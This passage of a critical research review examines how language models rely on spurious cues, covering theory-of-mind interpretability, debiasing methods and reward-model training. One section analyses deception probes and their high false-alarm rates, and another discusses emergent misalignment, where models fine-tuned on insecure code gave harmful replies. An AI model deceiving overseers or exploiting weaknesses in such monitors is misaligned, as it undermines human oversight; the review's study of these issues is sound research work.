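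Some stories add a sentence such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions." The researchers copied activations from stories where one character could observe the other into stories where he could not. Copying the activations at the added sentence in layers 10 to 23 changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the right drink. Copying the activations at the question and answer worked only after layer 31. Between those ranges, neither was enough alone, but copying both worked. This suggests that in those middle layers the model uses the question to retrieve something from the added sentence, and that the activations at the two places must match. The researchers think the model retrieves the observed character's label, but their evidence for this is preliminary.

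### How far the lookback result extends

Prakash and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They chose all three models because each answered over 80% of questions correctly both with and without the added sentence. They analysed only stories that the models got right, so the results don't explain the models' errors. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which answered 72% correctly without the sentence and 31% with it, may work differently.

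In stories with three characters, the three models still succeeded when no character could observe another, but none did so reliably when one could. Patching in Qwen gave the same pattern for the stories without observation.

The researchers also ran some of the experiments on BigToM. In one version of Noor's story, the right answer is almond milk, the second kind of milk mentioned. They inserted an activation from an unrelated story whose right answer, "thrilling plot", was the first of two options mentioned. In layers 33 to 51, this changed the answer to oat milk. Exchanging activations between true-belief and false-belief stories also had the predicted effects. Copying the activations for the sentence about what the character saw changed the answer up to layer 17, and copying those for the question changed it after layer 26.

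This is good evidence that the model uses similar steps for stories written by somebody else. However, the model stored the labels along quite different directions in the two sets of stories, so a tool built to read them in one set might fail in the other. Prakash and colleagues call the BigToM results preliminary. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) proposes that models also retrieve information in two ways that don't depend on order: through the item named in the question, and through a pointer from the answer to itself.

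These experiments are strong evidence against a shortcut based on wording, because the model's answers depend on who did what and who could observe whom. But every story states these facts outright, as in BigToM. The model doesn't have to infer that somebody can see through glass, which GPT-4 failed to do.

The steps are not specific to beliefs either, since the model could use the same lookups to answer "What did Carla put in the cup?" Sahin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a different set of interventions, mainly on the same Qwen model. One group of attention components in the middle layers responds when a representation, whether a belief or a photograph, differs from the present state of the world. A separate group in later layers retrieves the answer. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model also has computations specific to beliefs.

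Questions about what one character thinks another believes allow more shortcuts. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) classes such a question as solvable by a shortcut if a simpler question has the same answer, such as where the object really is or what one of the characters believes. In the false-belief version of the template stories about Anne, Sally and the milk, the answer to "Where does Anne think Sally will look?" is "fridge", which is also where Sally will look. In the second-order version, the answer is still "fridge", but both characters know that the milk is in the pantry, so no simpler question has the same answer.

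The study then examines Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B by patching and blocking attention from the question to one paragraph at a time. It treats a paragraph as critical if blocking attention to it cuts the probability of the model's original answer to less than about 37% of its previous value. This can show whether the model uses the paragraph that settles the full question or one that settles only a simpler question.

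### Decoding mental states from one layer

Li, Shi and Deng (2026), in *CoSToM*, asked which layers hold information about beliefs, desires and intentions in conversations. One copy of a model read a negotiation or an attempt at persuasion. The researchers inserted its activations from a single layer into a second copy, which had to answer a question such as how much each speaker wants food, water and firewood. The table gives some of the accuracies for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in percent.

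| Source of the activations | Negotiator's desire | Negotiator's belief | Negotiator's intention | Intention of the person being persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, for comparison | 39.8 | 19.6 | 18.0 | 87.8 |
| Layer 0 | 37.4 | 24.1 | 12.7 | 88.5 |
| Layer 2 | 40.8 | 25.0 | 13.9 | 87.1 |
| Layer 6 | 39.0 | 23.2 | 9.3 | 88.1 |
| Layer 10 | 22.4 | 11.5 | 5.8 | 72.6 |
| Layer 24 | 2.4 | 8.9 | 4.8 | 8.6 |

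Li and colleagues conclude that the model encodes mental states mainly in its early layers. A simpler explanation is that the second copy, which is a complete language model, does the reasoning itself. At layer 0, the activations contain little more than the words of the conversation, and the second copy can read those words. This would explain why its accuracy there is close to the base model's. Activations from later layers may do worse because they differ from the inputs the second copy normally processes. A useful control would ask about something that involves no mental states, such as which item the speakers mentioned first. If accuracy fell in the same way from layer to layer, the result would not be about theory of mind.

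*CoSToM* calls its method "causal tracing", but that term normally refers to activation patching, as it does in *Agentic Large Language Models*. In activation patching, the researcher inserts an activation into another run of the same model on the same task and sees whether the model's own output changes. *CoSToM* instead inserts activations from a negotiating model into a second copy and measures only the second copy's answer. This shows that the second copy uses the activations, but not that the first copy would have used the same information to choose its next offer. As evidence about the first copy, the method is an exceptionally powerful probe. To make it a causal test, the researchers would have to change a model's activations while it was negotiating and see whether its offers changed accordingly.

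### Training the early layers

Li and colleagues then tried to improve the activations. They added small sets of trainable weights, known as LoRA adapters, to the first copy's layers up to the chosen one and kept the second copy fixed. Training minimised

L = −log P(correct mental state | activations, question),

where P is the second copy's probability. They call this steering, although steering often means adding a fixed direction to the activations without any training. To produce a reply, the second copy receives the improved activations along with an instruction to negotiate or persuade.

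Training increased the accuracy of the decoded answers. For Llama, accuracy on one negotiator's desire rose from 2.4% to 51.5% at layer 24, and accuracy on the persuader's desire rose from 51.0% to 99.2% at layer 2. The second gain may be weak evidence of social reasoning, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was right about the persuader's desire 98% of the time without training.

The replies also improved. Human judges scored them from 0 to 1 on 100 negotiations. MindDial has a model estimate its partner's mental state before replying. "Adapters in all decoder layers" means training the second copy too.

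| | Llama: reasoning about mental states | Llama: coherence | Llama: strategy | Qwen: reasoning about mental states | Qwen: coherence | Qwen: strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.165 | 0.430 | 0.460 | 0.140 | 0.445 | 0.450 |
| MindDial, fine-tuned | 0.360 | 0.545 | 0.515 | 0.190 | 0.500 | 0.480 |
| Adapters in all decoder layers | 0.310 | 0.535 | 0.560 | 0.235 | 0.505 | 0.515 |
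| CoSToM | 0.485 | 0.580 | 0.595 | 0.565 | 0.710 | 0.680 |

The size of the gain depends on the judge. Li and colleagues emphasise a sixfold increase in Llama's reasoning score, from 0.081 to 0.499, but another Llama model assigned those scores. Human scores rose about threefold. GPT-5.1 rated Llama with adapters in all decoder layers slightly above CoSToM on coherence and strategy.

Better replies don't confirm the claim about early layers. Both methods train the same early layers of the first copy, so the comparison with adapters in all decoder layers tests whether also training the second copy helps. Testing the claim would require the same training with activations from a late layer, or with questions unrelated to mental states. Barez and colleagues warn more generally that an intervention can affect several features at once or work through an unintended route, so a successful intervention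 shows influence without explaining the mechanism.

### Deleting a cue from a classifier

Researchers can also use interventions to remove a cue they have found. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks et al., 2024) did this for a classifier that predicts a person's profession from a short biography. All the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the answer perfectly. As with "secretly" at 100% agreement, researchers could not use training errors to separate the cue from the cause.

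The classifier used the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. Individual numbers in an activation seldom have a clear meaning, so the researchers used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to express an activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. Many of these features respond to something recognisable, such as words associated with women.

They estimated each feature's indirect effect on the classifier's output, using zero as the replacement value, and found 67 features that mattered. They then looked at the texts that activated each one most strongly, judged that 55 had nothing to do with profession, and set those features to zero. They tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The last column shows how often the classifier's output matched the person's gender, ideally 50%.

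| | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy in the worst group | Match with gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 24.4% | 87.4% |
| 55 features deleted | 88.5% | 76.0% | 54.0% |
| Retrained after deletion | 93.1% | 89.0% | 52.0% |

The classifier was retrained on the original data, in which gender still perfectly predicted the label. It did not go back to using gender, since the features that carried that information were mostly gone.

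The people who inspected the features supplied the information that the data lacked. They had to recognise which features were about gender, but they did not need biographies of male nurses or female professors. Deleting the features they chose worked at least as well as deleting the 55 features that mattered most for predicting gender in the balanced data. The same approach failed with individual neurons, because the researchers could identify a meaning for almost none of them.

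The experiment used a very small model and an easily recognised cue. The method also requires sparse autoencoders for the model, which take a lot of computation to train, and it can't remove a cue that they fail to capture. Other methods remove cues during fine-tuning, without anyone inspecting features.

### Probes for deception

Some researchers hope to use probes to detect deception by language models. In *Position*, an article about research that describes AI failures in human terms, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) warn that such probes may respond to things that merely accompany deception. They tested two probes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had trained on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in 2025. None of the tests involved intentional deception, so any alarm was false.

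Both probes gave false alarms 87% to 100% of the time when the model was sarcastic, played a game called "Wrong Answers Only" or recited a lying character's line as an actor in rehearsal. The rate was below 36% when the model paraphrased or translated a lie, or spoke as an alien new to Earth. When the model spoke as a medieval peasant, one probe gave false alarms 96% of the time and the other 4%.

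Gupta and colleagues conclude that the probes detect role-play, false statements or the topic of deception instead of an intention to deceive. Their results don't show which of these is responsible. In their alien example, the model correctly names Russia as the largest country, so the low rate there may reflect true answers. In their paraphrase example, ordinary helpful text surrounds the lie. They averaged the probe's output over the whole response, so such text could have hidden a high output on the lie. They also trained neither probe themselves, and one of the two was trained on incomplete sentences, not full responses. They caution that the findings may not apply to other probes or models.

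The underlying problem is the same as with "secretly" and the character's absence.

| | Intends to mislead | Does not intend to mislead |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | Lie | Sarcasm, rehearsed line, honest mistake |
| True statement | Technically true but misleading answer | Ordinary answer |

If the training data contain only lies and ordinary answers, a probe for false statements and a probe for the intention to mislead will score the same. Gupta and colleagues recommend adding negative controls, such as sarcasm and honest mistakes, which share the surface features of deception without the intention. They also recommend matching deceptive and honest examples in topic, length and tone. The out-of-date photographs in Sahin and colleagues' study serve the same purpose for false beliefs.

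These controls test what a probe detects. To show that the model uses the detected representation, researchers would have to remove or change it and find that deception changes as predicted. Gupta and colleagues add that related behaviours should change less than deception does, and that the model's general abilities should stay intact, since a damaged model might deceive less only because it does everything worse.

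A probe that fails this second test can still be useful. The best direction for predicting a behaviour may differ from the best one for changing it, so a probe could detect the behaviour reliably without reading anything the model uses. It would still have to pass the negative controls, and these two probes flagged nearly every rehearsed line.

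## Correcting language models that rely on spurious cues, 2025 and 2026

Fine-tuning a language model on false-belief stories raises its score on similar stories, whether the model learns to track beliefs or only learns a pattern in the stories. Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* while looking for the best way to train theory of mind. They trained a model on Hi-ToM, a set of stories with questions about what one character thinks another thinks, up to the fourth order. The model answered over 95% of the third- and fourth-order questions correctly but only 89.5% of the first- and second-order ones, which should be easier for a model that works through nested beliefs.

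Checking by hand, they found a simple rule behind it. The rule is to name the place where the object was when the outermost character left the room. The outermost character is the one whose thought contains all the others. For a question about a single character's belief, this is close to the right rule. For a fourth-order question it ignores three of the four minds, yet it almost always gives the right answer. The rule scores 95% on the whole set and 99% on the third- and fourth-order questions, and the 99% is the figure in the abstract of *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*.

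### Auditing eight data sets

Zhong and colleagues then searched eight theory-of-mind data sets for similar rules. They give a language model a small sample of questions and answers, spread evenly over the question types, and ask it to propose shortcuts. They turn each proposal into a few lines of code and run it on other questions from the same data set. A rule h counts as a shortcut if the result is statistically significant and

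A(h) − A₀ ≥ 0.2,

where A(h) is the rule's accuracy and A₀ is the accuracy of random guessing or of always giving the most common answer, whichever is higher. A second check covers surface features, such as an option's length or the words it shares with the story. It measures how much each feature reduces uncertainty about the right answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, and flags the data set if the average is 0.15 or more. Like the search stage of UNMASK, the audit does not show that any particular model has learned the rules.

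Four data sets failed.

| Data set | Rule | Accuracy where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Hi-ToM | Name the object's place when the outermost character left | 95% |
| ExploreToM | If asked for a room, name the only or most prominent one | 98% |
| ExploreToM | If asked for a container, name the last one mentioned | 72% |
| ToMi | If the question includes "really" or "now", name the final container | 100% |
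| ToMi | If it includes "beginning", name the first container | 98% |
| FANToM | Reject any option with the phrase "does not provide" | 100% |
| FANToM | If asked whether someone knows a fact, answer "yes" if the short version of the conversation includes the name | 85% |

Only some of these rules use a spurious cue. The FANToM rule about the "does not provide" option clearly does, because rewording that option would not change which answer is right. But when a ToMi question asks where the apple really is, the final container is the right answer because the apple is in it. That question doesn't test theory of mind and isn't meant to, since questions about reality and memory serve as controls in this kind of test. The two ToMi rules together score 75% on the whole set, which includes these controls, so that figure reveals little about the belief questions.

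Zhong and colleagues conclude that belief questions are easier to answer with shortcuts than questions about intentions. They reason, plausibly, that a belief about an object's location is usually the object's actual location at some earlier moment, so a short program that tracks the object can find it. A model has to infer an intention or an attitude from what people do and want, because neither is a past state of the room. The four data sets that failed contain only tracking questions, while the four that passed (OpenToM, ToMATO, MMToM and MuMA-ToM) also include questions about mental states that have to be inferred this way.

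However, this compares data sets rather than question types. OpenToM, which includes many questions about location, passed. The 20-point threshold also applies to a whole data set, so a rule that gained 60 points on a quarter of the questions would add only 15 overall and go undetected. Zhong and colleagues call the four data sets that passed "shortcut-free" but acknowledge that undiscovered shortcuts may remain.

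### Rewarding right answers reached in writing

The training recipe uses reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, or its counterpart for images and video. The model writes out its reasoning and then an answer, and nobody has to write example reasoning for it to learn from. It earns one point for using the required format and one for the right answer. The model produces eight responses to each question, and the GRPO algorithm scores each one relative to the group. If all eight have the right format and two have the right answer, the average reward is 1.25. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives the two right responses a score of +1.73 and the six wrong ones −0.58. Training then makes the right responses more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

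This reward does not distinguish cues from causes, since a response that reaches the right answer by a shortcut earns the same two points as one that follows who saw what. Any protection the recipe gives against shortcuts would therefore have to come mostly from the choice of training data, and the experiments on transfer to other data sets broadly support this. The table compares the recipe's accuracy, in percent, with that of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model sees the question and learns to produce the right label directly.

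| | Trained on ExploreToM, tested on ExploreToM | Trained on ExploreToM, tested on Hi-ToM | Trained on OpenToM, tested on ToMATO | Trained on OpenToM, tested on ExploreToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 62.0 | 43.6 | 67.5 | 62.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 95.8 | 34.2 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| Reinforcement learning with reasoning | 94.3 | 35.3 | 70.4 | 71.0 |

After training on ExploreToM, both models did worse on Hi-ToM than the untrained model. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the shortcuts. But supervised fine-tuning on OpenToM, which passed the audit, lowered the score on ToMATO by even more, so a drop on a new data set doesn't by itself show that the training set contained shortcuts. The reinforcement-learning row is better evidence, because scores there rose or fell depending on the training data. However, one of the two gains is on ExploreToM, where simple rules score 87%.

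Language models acting as judges also rated the logical consistency of the written reasoning. The rating fell from 4.5 out of 10 to 1.0 after training on ExploreToM, but rose from 4.2 to 8.3 on OpenToM.

### How the trained models did on new tests

Reinforcement learning with reasoning beat supervised fine-tuning on all four data sets that passed the audit. The lower half of the table covers tests that differ from the training data.

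| Test | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenToM | 83.1 | 89.1 |
| ToMATO (conversations) | 87.9 | 90.0 |
| MMToM (text and video) | 74.3 | 83.3 |
| MuMA-ToM (text and video) | 75.2 | 81.1 |
| OpenToM second-order questions, after training on first-order ones | 65.3 | 74.3 |
| MMToM in five new settings, such as outer space | 69.0 | 80.9 |
| OpenToM with a cause edited | 66.0 | 81.2 |
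| ToMATO with a cause edited | 73.8 | 85.3 |

On OpenToM, the two methods both scored 95% on first-order questions. The gain came from second-order questions, where accuracy rose from 77% to 88%, and attitude questions, where it rose from 65% to 76%.

For the edited stories, GPT-5 changed a decisive detail, such as "like" to "dislike", so that the right answer changed. Both models lost accuracy, but the reinforcement-learning model lost about half as much. Zhong and colleagues also report a lower bound on how often a model that was right before the edit is still right after it:

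(a + b − 1) / a,

where a and b are the accuracies before and after. On OpenToM this gives 59% for the supervised model and 79% for the other. The bound comes entirely from the two averages, so it is not separate evidence. The true shares could be as high as 79% and 91%. A set of paraphrases that left the answer alone would have shown how much of each loss came from the rewriting itself.

The cause of the gains is less clear. Zhong and colleagues also ran the reinforcement learning without written reasoning, and accuracy fell to 78.7% on OpenToM and 87.1% on ToMATO, below supervised fine-tuning in both cases. They conclude that theory of mind needs both reinforcement learning and written reasoning, but they did not train a supervised model on written reasoning, because collecting good examples would have cost more. Without that comparison, they cannot rule out that the benefit comes from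 the extra computation a model does when it writes before answering. The supervised model also trained at a twentieth of the learning rate used for reinforcement learning. Suitable rates differ between the two methods, but the supervised model may have learned less as a result.

They also removed the final answer from the trained model's reasoning and gave the rest to the untrained model, whose accuracy on OpenToM rose from 46.4% to 74.7%. The reasoning evidently helps, though it may already contain the answer. A variant of the recipe comes closer to rewarding the genuine cause by adding a point when the model correctly names whose mind the question is about and whom or what the thought concerns. This raised accuracy to 90.6% on OpenToM and 91.9% on ToMATO.

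### Four places to intervene

The audit deals with shortcuts by discarding data. Four other methods keep the data, and each uses a causal graph to intervene between the question and the answer. Their experiments involve logic problems, insecure code, general question answering and the scoring of chatbot answers, so none bears directly on theory of mind.

| Method | Point of intervention | Assumed graph | Source of knowledge about the cue |
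|---|---|---|---|
| Letters in place of events | The wording of the question | Events → question ← logic → answer | A language model, shown two or three examples annotated by people |
| Projected updates | The weights, during fine-tuning | Task ← curator's intent → persona | No labels; an assumption that the cue dominates the update |
| Causal prompting | The written reasoning | Question → reasoning → answer, with a hidden common cause of question and answer | No labels; an assumption about where the bias acts |
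| Causal rubrics | A reward model's training pairs | Quality → reward ← question, with style only correlated | A language model names what matters, and nobody names the cues |

### Letters in place of events

A language model trained on many texts about smoking and lung cancer may answer a logic question about them from memory instead of from the premises. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (Gui and Ji, 2025) addresses this by replacing the events in each question with letters. GPT-4o-mini finds the events and substitutes placeholders, and a program then assigns capital letters to them at random so that no letter is associated with a particular answer. Gui and Ji fine-tune Qwen2.5-3B on the resulting questions and apply the same substitution to every new question at test time.

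In their graph, the events E and the logical structure S both shape the question X, but only S determines the answer Y. X is therefore a collider, which ties E and S together once the question is given. Gui and Ji write the prediction as

P(Y | X) = Σₑ,ₛ P(Y | s) P(s | X) P(e | X, s)

and locate the bias in the last factor. But that factor adds up to 1 over all events, so it drops out, and the formula is the same before and after the letters are randomised. The trouble must enter through P(s | X). A model that cannot read the logic reliably will use the events to guess it, just as the model in the first section fell back on "secretly". The substitution makes good sense on that account, even if the published derivation does not establish it.

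Gui and Ji used two data sets, PrOntoQA for deduction and CLadder for causal inference. Each has a test set with sensible events and an "anti-sense" test set, where events are swapped so that the statements conflict with common knowledge. The baseline is the same model fine-tuned on the original wording. In both rows of each pair, the model learned to write out its reasoning.

| Training | PrOntoQA, sensible | PrOntoQA, anti-sense | CLadder, sensible | CLadder, anti-sense |
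|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 examples, original | 99.5 | 70.8 | 68.0 | 68.9 |
| 100 examples, letters | 87.5 | 82.5 | 76.0 | 78.0 |
| Full data, original | 100 | 74.0 | 95.4 | 95.7 |
| Full data, letters | 99.5 | 93.0 | 93.1 | 94.6 |

The PrOntoQA results are what one would hope for. Ordinary fine-tuning left a gap of 26 points between sensible and anti-sense questions even with the full data, and the letters cut it to 6.5. With 100 examples there was a price, as accuracy on sensible questions fell by 12 points. (Gui and Ji put such losses "within 3%", which holds only for the larger training set.)

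On CLadder, ordinary fine-tuning did no worse on anti-sense questions than on sensible ones, so there was no visible reliance on event names to remove. Replacing the names with letters still added eight or nine points on both sets with 100 training examples. This gain probably came from GPT-4o-mini doing part of the problem, at test time as well as in training. It picks out the variables in each question and marks which phrases stand for their positive and negative states. The advantage disappeared with the full data, where the fine-tuned model had enough examples to learn this parsing itself. Having GPT-4o-mini rewrite the questions in the same format but keep the event names would separate its help from the effect of removing a cue.

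The method also requires that the names it replaces never affect the answer. Calling Sally's basket "M" loses nothing, but calling a glass box "M" hides the fact that she can see into it. In *Prompting Fairness* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025), people choose a social category, such as gender, that should not affect the answer and replace it with neutral labels in the prompt.

### Removing the strongest direction of an update

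Sometimes the unwanted correlation is in the answers a model learns to give. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful replies to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a confounder, the intent of the person who designed the data. That person wanted code from a malicious programmer who hides the flaws. This intent produced both the task (insecure code) and a persona (malice), so the two occur together in every example. When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as teaching material, the misalignment did not appear.

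Since training errors cannot separate the two, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues look for the difference in how the weights change. Their method, GRASP, first fine-tunes the model in the ordinary way. At each place where LoRA adapters alter the weights, it breaks the total change into simple patterns, each of which responds to one direction v in the layer's input and adds one direction u to its output. It keeps the strongest pattern and throws the fine-tuned weights away. Then it trains again from the start, replacing each gradient g with

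g′ = g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩uvᵀ,

which removes the part of the step that would strengthen this pattern. Elazar and colleagues made the same kind of subtraction from activations. Here it leaves alone whatever the model had already learned along that direction before fine-tuning, and only prevents new reliance on it.

Three assumptions take the place of labels. The persona pushes the weights in the same direction in every example. The task is varied, so its push is spread over many directions. And the persona's push is much the stronger, because the pretrained model did not expect malice to accompany code. Under these assumptions, the match between the pattern found and the true one, where 1 is perfect, is at least

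1 − 2m / (a√r),

apart from an error that shrinks as the data grow. Here a is the average strength of the persona's push, m that of the task's, and r the number of directions over which the task spreads. If a is ten times m and r is 25, the match is at least 0.96. If the two are equally strong and r is still 25, the bound falls to 0.6. If the task also has only one direction, the bound is −1 and guarantees nothing.

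GRASP finds whatever pattern dominates the update and relies on the assumption that this pattern is spurious, where other methods rely on labels. In the medical and political experiments described below, the strongest pattern carried about 60% of the update's variance, which confirms that one pattern dominates. But a narrow and unfamiliar task could dominate in the same way, and GRASP would then stop the model from learning it. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues advise inspecting the pattern before removing it, which reintroduces human judgement.

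Their main test used a 32-billion-parameter coding model. CAFT, a 2025 method from Casademunt and colleagues, removes a labelled concept from the activations during training. The last column shows the share of held-out coding prompts on which the model wrote insecure code, which is the task in this experiment.

| | Misaligned, coherent replies only | Misaligned, all replies | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
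| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 59.1% | 93.9% |
| CAFT, better of two versions on misalignment | 0.5% | Not stated | 84.8% |
| Same projection with a labelled direction, two passes through the data | 3.3% | 9.8% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, two passes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, three passes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.3% |

The direction found without labels did better than the labelled one. If the strongest pattern had been the task, removing it should have ruined the results in the last column. GRASP used more computation, since its three passes followed an ordinary run of about two passes. Extra passes alone would not explain the zeros, because a second pass with the labelled direction brought the misalignment back. Projecting out a random pattern, or the second strongest, would better test whether the choice of pattern matters.

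The other two tests are weaker. After training on bad medical advice, a 1.5-billion-parameter model gave misaligned replies 2.5% of the time, and GRASP reduced this to 0.6%, a drop from roughly 20 replies in 800 to five. After training on financial posts from Reddit, mostly by right-leaning writers, a similar model drifted to the right on unrelated political topics. GRASP cut the drift by more than half and raised the quality of the model's financial advice from 0.77 to 0.99 on a five-point scale. However, the model had scored 1.69 before any fine-tuning, so on this task not training on those posts would have worked better than applying GRASP.

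### Written reasoning as a mediator

Front-door adjustment can estimate a causal effect when the confounder is unmeasured. It uses a mediator, a variable that carries the whole effect of a cause on its outcome. *Debiasing Large Language Models via Adaptive Causal Prompting with Sketch-of-Thought* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats a model's written reasoning R as the mediator between the question Q and the answer A. It treats biases from pretraining as the hidden confounder U, which affects both Q and A.

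The formula has two parts. Nothing confounds the question and the reasoning in this graph, so P(r | q) needs no correction. The reasoning and the answer are linked by a back-door path, R ← Q ← U → A, which adjusting for the question blocks. Combining the two gives

P(a | do(q)) = Σᵣ P(r | q) Σ_q′ P(a | r, q′) P(q′),

where q′ runs over all questions, not just the one asked.

In an invented example, half of the questions contain "secretly". The reasoning concludes that Sally did not see the move in 80% of the questions with the word and 20% of those without it. The model answers "basket" at these rates:

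| | Reasoning: Sally did not see | Reasoning: Sally saw |
|---|---|---|
| Question with "secretly" | 95% | 45% |
| Question without it | 75% | 5% |

The unadjusted probability of "basket" is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.85 with the word and 0.19 without it. Front-door adjustment first averages each column over the two kinds of question, which gives 85% and 25%. The adjusted probability is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.73 with the word and 0.37 without it. The word's apparent effect falls from 66 percentage points to 36, and all of the remaining effect passes through the reasoning.

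Li and colleagues print the formula without the weight P(q′), and later drop the sum over q′ because the question is fixed. This leaves Σᵣ P(r | q) P(a | r, q), which equals P(a | q) by the law of total probability. In the example, it gives 0.85, the unadjusted figure. For tasks that come with background documents, they use a version that also conditions on the documents, and the same simplification removes the adjustment there too.

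In practice, the worked examples in the prompt do vary. They come from other questions, each with a faulty line of reasoning and a corrected one, and are supposed to approximate the missing average. But the method picks the two examples most similar to the reasoning at hand, whereas the formula averages over all questions in proportion to how common they are.

Three of the graph's assumptions are doubtful. First, it assumes that the question affects the answer only through the reasoning, but the model still has access to the question when it answers. Gui and Ji make this objection to written reasoning in general. Second, it assumes that U does not affect the reasoning, although the same weights, with the same biases, produce both the reasoning and the answer. Li and colleagues reply that models tend to start reasoning correctly and go wrong at the last step, which, if true, would make the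 bias in the reasoning smaller but not zero. Third, it includes an arrow from U to Q, but a model's biases do not affect what a user asks. Without that arrow, there is no confounding to correct, and editing the question would be enough to measure its effect.

The full procedure generates nine short pieces of reasoning per question, sorts them into four clusters by similarity, and asks for three answers from the centre of each cluster. It weights each answer by the size of its cluster. Suppose the clusters contain five, two, one and one pieces, all three answers from the largest are "box", and the other nine are "basket". A plain vote over the twelve answers gives "basket", but the weighted vote gives "box" by 5/9 to 4/9. Li and colleagues criticise majority voting for amplifying a model's biases, but this weighting follows the majority of the nine pieces of reasoning.

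The table gives GPT-3.5-turbo's results in percent. On HotpotQA, an answer must match exactly to count as correct. The earlier causal method, from Zhang and colleagues, uses the standard front-door graph and longer reasoning.

| | GSM8K (arithmetic) | StrategyQA | HotpotQA | FEVER (fact-checking) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line of reasoning | 41.8 | 58.8 | 40.5 | 47.1 |
| Majority vote over several | 62.0 | 72.8 | 54.7 | 54.6 |
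| Earlier causal prompting | 84.2 | 74.0 | 57.1 | 77.1 |
| New method without weighting | 78.6 | 77.8 | 55.9 | 71.4 |
| New method | 81.5 | 84.5 | 61.3 | 79.5 |

Most of the improvement over majority voting on arithmetic and fact-checking remains without the weighting, so it must come from the corrected examples, the second attempt at each answer, and the 21 responses to every question. On HotpotQA, the weighting accounts for most of the improvement. The gains are real, at least for these older models, but they come from a more elaborate form of voting, and the experiments do not test whether the models rely less on any spurious cue.

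### Paired answers for a reward model

Developers often train language models to produce answers that a second model, the reward model, scores highly. The reward model learns from pairs of answers in which people or other models preferred one to the other. Preferred answers tend to be longer or better formatted, and a reward model that relies on those cues will make the language model long-winded.

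*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* assumes that the true reward depends only on the question and a few attributes of quality, such as accuracy and relevance. It treats length, formatting and other, unknown features as correlated with these attributes but as having no effect on the reward when the attributes are held fixed. The method, Crome, uses Gemini 2.0 Flash to list the attributes that matter for a question and to rewrite answers to be better or worse on one of them. Each of these cause edits produces a pair of answers in which one is clearly better.

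The matching cue edits would be pairs of equal quality that differ only in style. The researchers tried two kinds, paraphrases and rewrites of the worse answer that bring its content up to the level of the better one. Both risk changing the quality by accident. Their preferred solution avoids editing altogether: it takes two existing answers, places them under an unrelated question and labels the pair a tie, since neither answers it. Training minimises

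−Σ log σ(Δ) − (λ/2) Σ_ties [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)],

where Δ is the difference between the two scores (the winner's minus the loser's in the first sum) and σ turns it into a probability. The second sum is smallest when Δ is zero. For a tied pair with Δ = 2 its term is 1.13, against 0.69 at zero, so the model pays for preferring the longer of two irrelevant answers. This does not guarantee that it will ignore length when both answers are relevant. That is a matter for experiment, as it was with the penalties for counterfactual invariance.

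The baselines are a standard reward model and RRM, a 2024 method that also adds artificial pairs. The method being tested and both baselines started from Gemma-2-9B and learned from the same preference data. RewardBench measures how often a reward model picks the better answer.

| | RewardBench average | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81.2 | 63.6 | 77.5 | 85.9 |
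| RRM | 82.5 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 87.3 |
| Crome | 87.8 | 72.3 | 87.1 | 94.4 |
| Crome, with a weaker model writing the edits | 85.2 | 68.8 | 83.5 | 91.1 |

reWordBench tests reliance more directly by rewriting the RewardBench items in ways that should not change the verdict, such as by paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant text. Crome scored higher than RRM there too, but its accuracy on the rewritten items was 19.8% lower, in relative terms, than on the originals, compared with 21.5% lower for RRM. Crome is therefore more accurate overall but only slightly less sensitive to irrelevant changes. The version that did best on reWordBench used the quality-matched rewrites, which were the closest of the alternatives to a true cue edit, while the version with unrelated questions did best on RewardBench.

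Adding any of the tied pairs gave better results than cause edits alone, so the ties do contribute. Gemini's own knowledge could also have contributed, since it enters through every edited answer. When the researchers used Gemma-3-27B instead, the lead over RRM on RewardBench fell from 5.3 points to 2.6. They take the remaining lead as a sign that the causal method is what matters, but the drop is equally clear evidence that the teacher model matters. Some of the gain could also come from a filter that keeps only the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or unsure. Learning from Failure also concentrates on hard examples, and it needs no causal graph. An equal number of ordinary preference pairs, written by Gemini and passed through the same filter, would be a fairer baseline than either of the two in the table.
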